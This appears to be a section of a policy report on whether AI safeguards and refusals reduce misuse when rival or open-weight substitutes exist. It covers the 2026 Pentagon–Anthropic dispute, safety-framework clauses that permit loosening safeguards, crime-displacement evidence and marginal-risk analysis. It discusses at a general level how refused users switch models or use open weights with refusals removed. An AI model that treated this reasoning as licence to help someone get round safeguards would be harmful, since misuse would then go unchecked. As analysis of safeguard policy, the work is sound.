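The quickest substitute is often another company's hosted model. In spring 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were within about four points of each other on Epoch AI's index, half the average gap between open and hosted models. A user refused by one company can open an account with another in minutes, without a powerful computer or technical skill.

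*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that protection against misuse varies widely between providers, so someone refused by one model could look for another that will help.

This kind of substitute is available sooner than an open model, but its provider can take it away by banning the user or improving the filters.

A developer's plans for handling dangerous abilities affect how soon an unprotected substitute appears. Many leading companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the abilities they consider dangerous and the protection a model needs once it has them. OpenAI and Google do, and both release some open-weight models as well as hosted ones. Z.ai published no such framework for GLM-5.2, The Next Web reports. For GLM-5.3 it did add systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen, and it delayed publishing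 the weights. But without a published framework, outsiders can't tell in advance what Z.ai would consider too dangerous to release.

### What safety frameworks allow when a rival has weaker safeguards

A rival's unprotected model can also weaken the safeguards on other models, because companies have reserved the right to loosen their own in response. The reasoning is about marginal risk. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, refusing to provide it prevents less harm than before and annoys legitimate customers.

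OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has the most detailed clause on responding to less safeguarded rivals. If another developer releases a model with a high level of a dangerous ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that ability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

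The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar exception with different conditions. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another company passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and push the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is looser than either. It presents its protections as recommendations for the industry and says Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, but it doesn't list conditions for a change.

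Because open models are only months behind, situations like these will arise often. GLM-5.3 fits the description in OpenAI's clause fairly well for hacking. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is easy to keep when the other model is open, since anyone can download a version with its refusals removed, and almost any filter is more protective than that. The more important condition is that lower safeguards must not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Whether OpenAI could meet it depends on how many of the people it now refuses would seek out the other model.

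## Government and military use

A government can replace a provider more easily than most customers can because it has money, technical staff and legal authority. It can also refuse to buy unless the provider changes its terms. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did this to Anthropic. The lawsuits that followed made public much about what a provider still controls once its model is on a military network.

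### What a provider controls on a classified network

A provider can restrict a government customer's use of its models by setting limits in the contract or usage policy, training the model to refuse certain requests, running the model on machines the provider controls, placing its own staff with the customer, or declining to supply the next version. On a classified network, most of these measures become weaker or disappear.

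The clearest evidence concerns Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national-security users, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025 through partner companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how little control Anthropic has over a model after handing it over in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

| Means of control | What Anthropic kept on Claude Gov |
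|---|---|
| Usage policy | The customer's promise, with no technical way to enforce it |
| Trained behaviour | Whatever Anthropic trained into the version it delivered |
| Filters and monitoring | A monitor that scores prompts for risk but can't block them, and whose scores Anthropic can't see |
| Control of hosting | No ability to access, alter or shut down the model |
| Staff involvement | Responding to the Pentagon's feedback and requests |
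| Future versions | The choice of whether to supply them |

Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive hacking, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which means leaving the decision to kill to a machine. But Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would learn of a breach only if somebody told it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used Claude in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

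Trained refusals persist because they are in the model's weights, but they can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

Training is poorly suited to enforcing Anthropic's two limits. Someone building a surveillance system can divide the work into ordinary steps, such as matching two lists of names. A single step doesn't show whose names they are or whether a person will review the result before anyone acts on it.

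A delivered Claude model doesn't change. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before approving it for use. Anthropic's remaining technical leverage is therefore its control over the next version. When hosted models improve every few months, a customer stuck with an old one soon falls behind, unless a rival offers a newer model.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, a February 2026 blog post, OpenAI describes a different arrangement, in which its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates. That should give OpenAI more control than Anthropic had, provided the software can block requests and OpenAI's security-cleared staff can see what it flags.

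### From the 2025 contracts to the blacklisting

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI workflows for national-security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous killing.

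On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second as essential to national security.

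Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

On 3 March Hegseth made a formal determination under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national-security system, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

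Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had signed the memo justifying the designation. In it he called Anthropic a hostile party that might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He also objected to the company's statements to the press and complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

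### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under § 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The § 3252 case went to Judge Lin in San Francisco. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the measures while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Lin found that officials had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising the government, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused § 3252. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, which might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivery. Lin was not convinced, partly because officials were already discussing how to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model in sensitive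 work. She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

The appeals court was more deferential, and on 8 April it declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges wrote that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" and were reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

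On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges disagreed mainly about what the word "risk" covers. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Under § 4713, a supply-chain risk can come from someone who might "manipulate" a system to "deny" its operation. Anthropic argued that this requires hostile intent. The majority read the words to cover a supplier that can restrict what the system does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned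 that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The court's majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can't switch off a model it has delivered, so the most likely cause of such a failure would be a trained refusal. Trained refusals, the safeguard that survives best on a classified network, are therefore also the one that most worries the military.

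Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Lin's ruling removed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

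On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude was still in force at the start of December 2026.

If the September decision stands, other providers that want military contracts will have a reason to leave out usage restrictions, or to word them so that they forbid only what the law already forbids.

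### What the other companies accepted

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents for all four companies through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Many passages are redacted, but the original 2025 agreements show that each company agreed to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, take part in simulated crises, and forecast the risks of its own future models. In return, it could receive briefings on military missions and plans. This arrangement gives the companies' staff knowledge of what the military wants, and probably some informal influence, but the advisory role doesn't include a right to stop the military from acting.

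OpenAI signed an amended agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Under it, OpenAI engineers work inside the military and can support combat commands. The amendment has a "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted entirely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI. This is only weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks. Hegseth's January order applied to every contract for AI services, so both companies presumably accepted "any lawful use".

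OpenAI says it kept limits much like Anthropic's. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon deal reflected a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. In September an OpenAI spokesman also listed a ban on using its technology for high-stakes automated decisions.

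The weapons clause that OpenAI published in February bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's ban had no such condition. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the clause by changing its policy later. But the clause doesn't prohibit an autonomous weapon that those policies already allowed. The Intercept concludes in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that the deal ultimately permits whatever the government considers legal.

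OpenAI's models for national-security work may also differ in how often they refuse requests. One document describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for this work, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the document was an early draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation, and later said it wasn't the final version. A Pentagon spokesman says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The final agreement has a section with the same heading, but its text is redacted.

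The documents show that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, but not that OpenAI agreed to reduce them. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without the redacted text or tests of the delivered models.

### How long it took to replace Claude

The dates of the changeover are unusually well documented for a case in which a customer replaced a model after a refusal. The switch was also demanding because, according to Michael, the Pentagon had relied on a single model and had no second supplier in place.

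The dates of the main steps come from the court order, the contract documents and three news reports. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) covers the agreements of 1 May. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) covers the additions to GenAI.mil, and Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) covers the final stage.

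| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publicly refuses | 26 February | 0 |
| OpenAI signs for classified networks | 27 February | 1 |
| Pentagon announces agreements with seven companies | 1 May | 64 |
| ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini on GenAI.mil | 31 August | 186 |
| About 90% of classified work has moved | 10 September | 196 |
| Planned completion | 30 September | 216 |

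The Pentagon found a willing supplier in a day but needed more than six months to move most of the work off Claude. Replacement models already existed, but contracts, security approval and software that contractors had built around Claude caused delays. Some systems moved faster, including Maven, the data and targeting system made by the software company Palantir. Michael said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". The project as a whole missed its 180-day deadline at the start of September.

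Nobody has published what the changeover cost the government. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced terminated contracts and had to rebuild products for government customers. Anthropic told the court it might lose between half and all of its Pentagon-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total 2026 revenue. Those were forecasts of what would happen if every measure took full effect, which the injunction prevented.

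There is no good public comparison of the models' performance either. Michael said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had pushed for the changeover and had reason to call it a success. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's lack of features such as the ability to build AI agents, so the remark isn't evidence that the replacement models were worse.

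In the short term, Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the military from using Claude. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that, after Hegseth announced his ban, US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. This did not necessarily violate Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibited autonomous killing but not help with finding targets. There is no public evidence that the refusal prevented any particular act of surveillance or autonomous strike.

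Anthropic's public refusal seems to have affected a competitor's terms. After signing its contract with the Pentagon, OpenAI faced criticism from its own employees, and many users uninstalled ChatGPT. Within days it amended the contract to prohibit domestic surveillance using commercially obtained data, Palazzolo reported for The Information. Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services. People who argue that substitutes make a refusal pointless tend to miss this effect. The refusal gave OpenAI's staff and customers something to compare OpenAI's contract with.

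The next provider to refuse will probably have less influence on the Pentagon's choices, because several models are now in place. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) lists SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Nvidia publishes open-weight models, and Reflection has set out to develop them. If the Pentagon holds the weights of a good enough model, it can keep using that model even if every provider of hosted models objects.

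### Who should set the limits

The strongest reason to leave the limits to an elected government is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. Commanders also need to know that their equipment will work, and an officer under missile attack can't wait for a company's permission to use it. Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

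Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations were making decisions about warfare "that are ultimately state obligations".

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a limit agreed before a sale is not a veto over operations. The Pentagon knew the terms and could use another supplier, which it did. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The phone call was a way to get an exception to a ban, so the ban would have been stricter without it.

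They can also object that under "all lawful uses" the government largely decides for itself what is lawful, often in secret, and years can pass before a court rules. The law may also have relied on practical obstacles that AI removes. An agency that buys millions of people's location records can't do much with them if analysts have to read each one, but a model can read them all.

A supporter of the government's position would answer that Congress should close such gaps, because a company's limit covers only its own product and its managers can change it. The Pentagon dispute supports this argument, since Anthropic kept its limits and the work went to companies with different ones. But Congress may take years to act, and until then a supplier's terms may be the only written restriction on a new use.

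Anthropic has a better justification for its limit on autonomous weapons than for its limit on mass surveillance. Its objection to autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability, on which a developer has expertise. The Pentagon can test that judgment, and the reason for the limit goes away if the models become reliable enough. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is about rights, on which an AI company has no special expertise. That limit is better defended as a refusal to take part in something the company considers wrong.

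A company can have that freedom without governing the military, as long as the military is equally free to buy elsewhere. Hegseth's order to contractors went beyond both freedoms by punishing the company in its unrelated business. Lin found that order unlawful, and the appeals court's decision concerned only the narrower exclusion under § 4713.

### States that do not need a foreign provider

The Pentagon replaced one American provider with others. Some governments don't need a foreign provider's agreement, because they can use open-weight models or build their own.

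In a June 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, including some from the military's Academy of Military Science, described adapting a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama into a military assistant called ChatBIT, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for model training.

By 2025 the Chinese military was looking mainly to Chinese models. That October, Reuters reported on a review of research papers, patents and procurement records, many of which mentioned DeepSeek's models. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out combat-support missions autonomously. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. These records are good evidence of what the Chinese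 military wants and what its suppliers are developing, but much weaker evidence of what it has put into service. Reuters could not confirm that all the products existed.

The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, had trained its own language model on a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian communications. The model was meant to answer questions about people under surveillance. It was still in training in late 2024, and it was unclear whether the unit had begun using it. Foreign providers' usage policies don't apply to a model like this.

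France has signed a framework agreement with Mistral, a French company, for its armed forces to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Mistral could still negotiate limits, as Anthropic did, but any dispute would be between the French government and a company subject to French law.

Autonomous weapons may not need a language model. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August 2026 on fully autonomous drones that run machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. A military contractor can train its own small image-recognition model, which is enough for a drone to recognise and follow a vehicle. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare therefore applies only to uses of Claude.

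States that have their own models sometimes still want a foreign one, as in the case of the Chinese defence researcher who used Claude alongside a self-hosted model. Anthropic's safeguards could deny that researcher a better tool, but they couldn't stop the project from continuing on other models. Detecting the account also gave Anthropic a rare view of the project.

### Rules that bind states directly

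The law of armed conflict applies to a military whichever AI model it uses. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and not launch an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with its military advantage. A commander who uses AI to choose a target still has all of these duties.

The law of armed conflict applies to many military uses that a provider's safeguards can't reach, including strikes planned with open-weight or secret domestic models. But it has no general ban on autonomous weapons, and it doesn't regulate a government's surveillance of its own citizens in peacetime. Enforcement is weak because it depends mostly on states investigating their own forces, usually after people have died. The United States, China and Israel are not members of the International Criminal Court.

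In the United States, the Constitution and surveillance statutes limit what the government may collect about Americans. The main policy on weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

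The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. A president can likewise replace the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI and national security at any time, and outsiders generally can't go to court to enforce it. The EU's AI Act is much firmer law, but it exempts military uses.

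International commitments on human control are vaguer still. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account of the discussion, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

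Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even a written version would be hard to verify, because satellite images, which can be used to count missile silos, can't show whether an officer considered a target carefully or approved it in a few seconds along with hundreds of others.

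## Whether safeguards prevent harm when substitutes exist

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, a rival signed a contract the next day. People who think deployment safeguards achieve little expect something similar whenever a provider refuses anyone. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model good enough for the harmful task exists outside the provider's control, or soon will.
2. The people who would do the harm can obtain that model and run it.
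3. If the provider refuses them, they switch to it.
4. A safeguard that only diverts people to another model prevents no harm.

If all four are true of a particular person and task, the safeguard achieves nothing in that case. But each may be only partly true, and the shortfalls multiply. Suppose, for example, that 90% of the people a provider refuses get another model working, that this model makes their attempts 80% as likely to succeed, and that one in ten of them gets caught because of the extra effort. The remaining harm is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65% of the harm without the safeguard. So even with figures fairly generous to the objection, the safeguard prevents about a third of the harm.

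### Getting hold of another model

Adequate substitutes already exist for many harmful tasks, and open models trail hosted ones by only three to seven months overall. This is less true for long attacks with many steps. A substitute expected within months also doesn't help someone who wants to attack this week.

Whether a person can use an open model depends on what else they have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes would-be attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A downloaded model can make up for some missing knowledge and skill, but it doesn't provide a laboratory, accomplices or a rented server.

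The criminal group from the earlier test case has most of what it needs, including the knowledge to use the results. The novice who wants to grow a virus is in a worse position, because the models that run on a cheap laptop contain less knowledge than the strongest ones and the novice is least able to spot a wrong answer.

### Whether people switch after a refusal

Nobody has published a measurement of how many people move to another model after a refusal. Commey lists "migration to substitute services" among the evidence that AI and cloud companies should collect. This is hard to collect because a provider can see that someone has stopped asking, but not whether they gave up or downloaded another model, such as GLM-5.3.

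Anthropic's misuse reports show that some people switch models when they are blocked. The covert platform behind the chikungunya research sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude refused. The bird flu researcher, blocked on stronger versions of Claude, continued with two weaker ones. These were committed professionals whom Anthropic picked out as notable cases, so they are weak evidence of how a typical user reacts. The platform case also counts partly against the objection, because its operator could already use another company's model yet returned to Claude within days of a ban, which suggests that the alternative wasn't as good.

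Criminologists have studied for decades whether offenders find substitutes when a crime becomes harder to commit. Offenders may move to another place, time, target or method, which researchers call displacement. Crimes that the prevention measure didn't target may also fall, which researchers call diffusion of benefits. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the circumstances of a crime instead of the offender's character. They found that displacement was the exception and that, when it did occur, it was on average smaller than the gains from prevention. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives their results by type of displacement.

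| What might change | Times researchers looked | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All types | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Among the types of crime displacement, switching to another AI model is most like a change of method, which showed up in 11 of 49 checks. Two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement, so the 22% is a share of checks, not of offenders. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide. Some displacement also goes unnoticed, for instance when offenders move to another jurisdiction or take up internet fraud, and someone who starts running a model at home would be just as hard to detect.

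Later work on policing supports this. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011), Bowers, Johnson and colleagues concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that diffusion of benefits was more likely.

The research is probably more useful for predicting who will switch than how many will. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals and people who want money tend to look for another opportunity, while opportunistic offenders tend to stop. After New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crimes at the machines fell, with no evidence that offenders had turned to other kinds of robbery. Even determined offenders lose time while they look for new places or learn new methods.

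Offenders also prefer what they already know, so displacement is most likely when a similar opportunity is close by. A casual shoplifter, for example, may not travel to a distant supermarket. For AI, this supports the objection, because a rival's chat app looks much like the one that refused and takes minutes to join. Setting up a model on a rented server is a bigger change, so a refusal should prevent more opportunistic misuse when the other popular services refuse the same request.

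Refusals might also put people off using other services. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, argue that crime prevention can reduce crime beyond its intended targets, partly because offenders don't know how far the increased risk extends. Someone banned by Anthropic for asking about nerve agents might assume that OpenAI is watching for the same thing. That is plausible, but no one has tested it on AI users.

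The analogy between crime prevention and AI safeguards is weakest for the worst harms. A town that halves burglary has done well even if some burglars move elsewhere, but a single determined group that switches models could cause an epidemic. People planning mass murder are also more like career criminals than casual shoplifters, so they are probably more likely to look for a substitute. The crime research is therefore better evidence that safeguards reduce harassment, petty fraud and impulsive violence than that they stop terrorists.

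### What switching costs an attacker

Safeguards can reduce harm even when a person they block switches to another model, because that person may start later, use a worse tool or get caught.

Delaying an attacker's access to a capable model can prevent harm. If a software company fixes a flaw in March, an attacker who gets the model in April can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the update. A delay also helps if the attacker loses interest or the police find them first. A delay helps much less against a pathogen for which nobody is preparing a vaccine or better detection.

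In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimated that the two weaker models gave the researcher far less help than the newer Opus 5 gave with the smallpox-related application. The projects were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a person can successfully switch to a weaker model and still lose most of the benefit.

Refusals have a mixed effect on detection. In the chikungunya case, a blocked grant application helped prompt the investigation that uncovered the whole platform. But users also learn from a refusal that the provider has noticed something, and the provider can no longer monitor those who then move to their own hardware. A provider investigating a fraud network might learn more by watching it for a few days before banning the accounts. Waiting is much harder to justify when a user is seeking instructions for a pathogen, because the user keeps any information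 the model has already given them.

For some requests, diverting the user to another model prevents almost no harm. Nearly any model can write a convincing phishing email, an attacker can switch models within minutes, and a slightly clumsier email may work just as well. A refusal might still expose the attacker's account to the provider, but the email will probably be sent anyway.

### Marginal risk

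Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure the marginal risk of open models against closed models or older technology, such as web search. They set out six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
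4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) proposes assessing open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technologies such as web search. The paper applies this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judges the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies aren't necessarily wrong, but they don't show on their own that open models make society less safe.

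Kapoor and colleagues also judged the marginal risk of open models for finding software flaws to be low, because attackers already had automated tools for this, there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully, and defenders could use the same models. They found a considerable marginal risk for faked sexual images of real people, because open image models let people without special skills make pictures of a specific person, many ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, and users could easily remove the safeguards.

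The February 2024 finding on software flaws rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that AI wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are less certain now that anyone can use GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes into working attacks. The finding was reasonable at the time, but it can't settle the question for the models of late 2026.

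OpenAI used similar reasoning when it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The model card also examines whether publishing the larger model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

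In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made gpt-oss as dangerous as they could and compared the modified model with OpenAI's hosted o3 model. In biology, they also compared it with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Area | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
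| Biology, tests with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

On most of the biology tests, an existing open model scored about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", and its safety advisers concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss didn't reach that level. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

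Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added. That makes their conclusion that the added risk was small more convincing. But most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack, and the differences between models were sometimes within the margin of error.

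A more basic problem with marginal risk is that it depends on what other companies have already done. If two companies each offer a model that on its own would raise the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1% to 3%, each can truthfully claim that its model adds no risk while the other is available. But the risk is still three times what it would be with neither model.

Small steps can have a similar effect. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 3%, they raise it by 34% in total, although each looks minor compared with the one before. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, the total danger a model poses regardless of what else exists. Scores were already high on one of their tests, which measured practical knowledge relevant to biological threats. Zhang points out that the best open and closed models scored within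 five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

Clauses that let companies loosen their safeguards when a rival's are weaker could lower standards across the industry. If each company compares itself only with its least careful competitor, each can weaken its safeguards without appearing to add much risk.

### How long an attacker stays without a substitute

A safeguard's value against someone who will eventually switch to a substitute depends on how long the switch takes. In Commey's model, an actor who finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year has a probability of e^(−λt) of having found none after t years, and waits 1/λ years on average.

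| Rate (λ) | Average wait | Chance of still having no substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 82% |
| 0.95 | About 1 year | 39% |
| 4 | 3 months | 2% |

The middle rate is Commey's baseline for sophisticated attackers, and the other two come from his examples of unusual cases. If a provider published an equally useful model today, everyone who could run it would have it at once, so the last column also gives the share of the model's usefulness that publishing it would add for each actor at the one-year mark. After a year, keeping the model restricted still withholds most of that usefulness from the slowest actor but almost none from the fastest.

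Opportunistic actors, who would misuse a convenient chat app but wouldn't go looking for another model, have a switching rate close to zero. Safeguards affect them most because nearly all the extra ability they could gain depends on whether the app helps them. The crime research is consistent with this. Their switching rate can rise, however, if someone makes an app that runs an "uncensored" model and is as easy to use as ChatGPT, because switching would then take little determination.

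Nobody has measured these rates. Estimates of how far open models lag can't replace them, because a particular gang doesn't get a model working the moment it is published. It is also unrealistic to assume a constant rate. Many people gained a substitute on the same day when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, whereas the formula treats them as finding one gradually and independently. The real chance of still lacking a substitute probably stays high for a while and then drops sharply after a major release.

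### How refusals can delay defenders more than attackers

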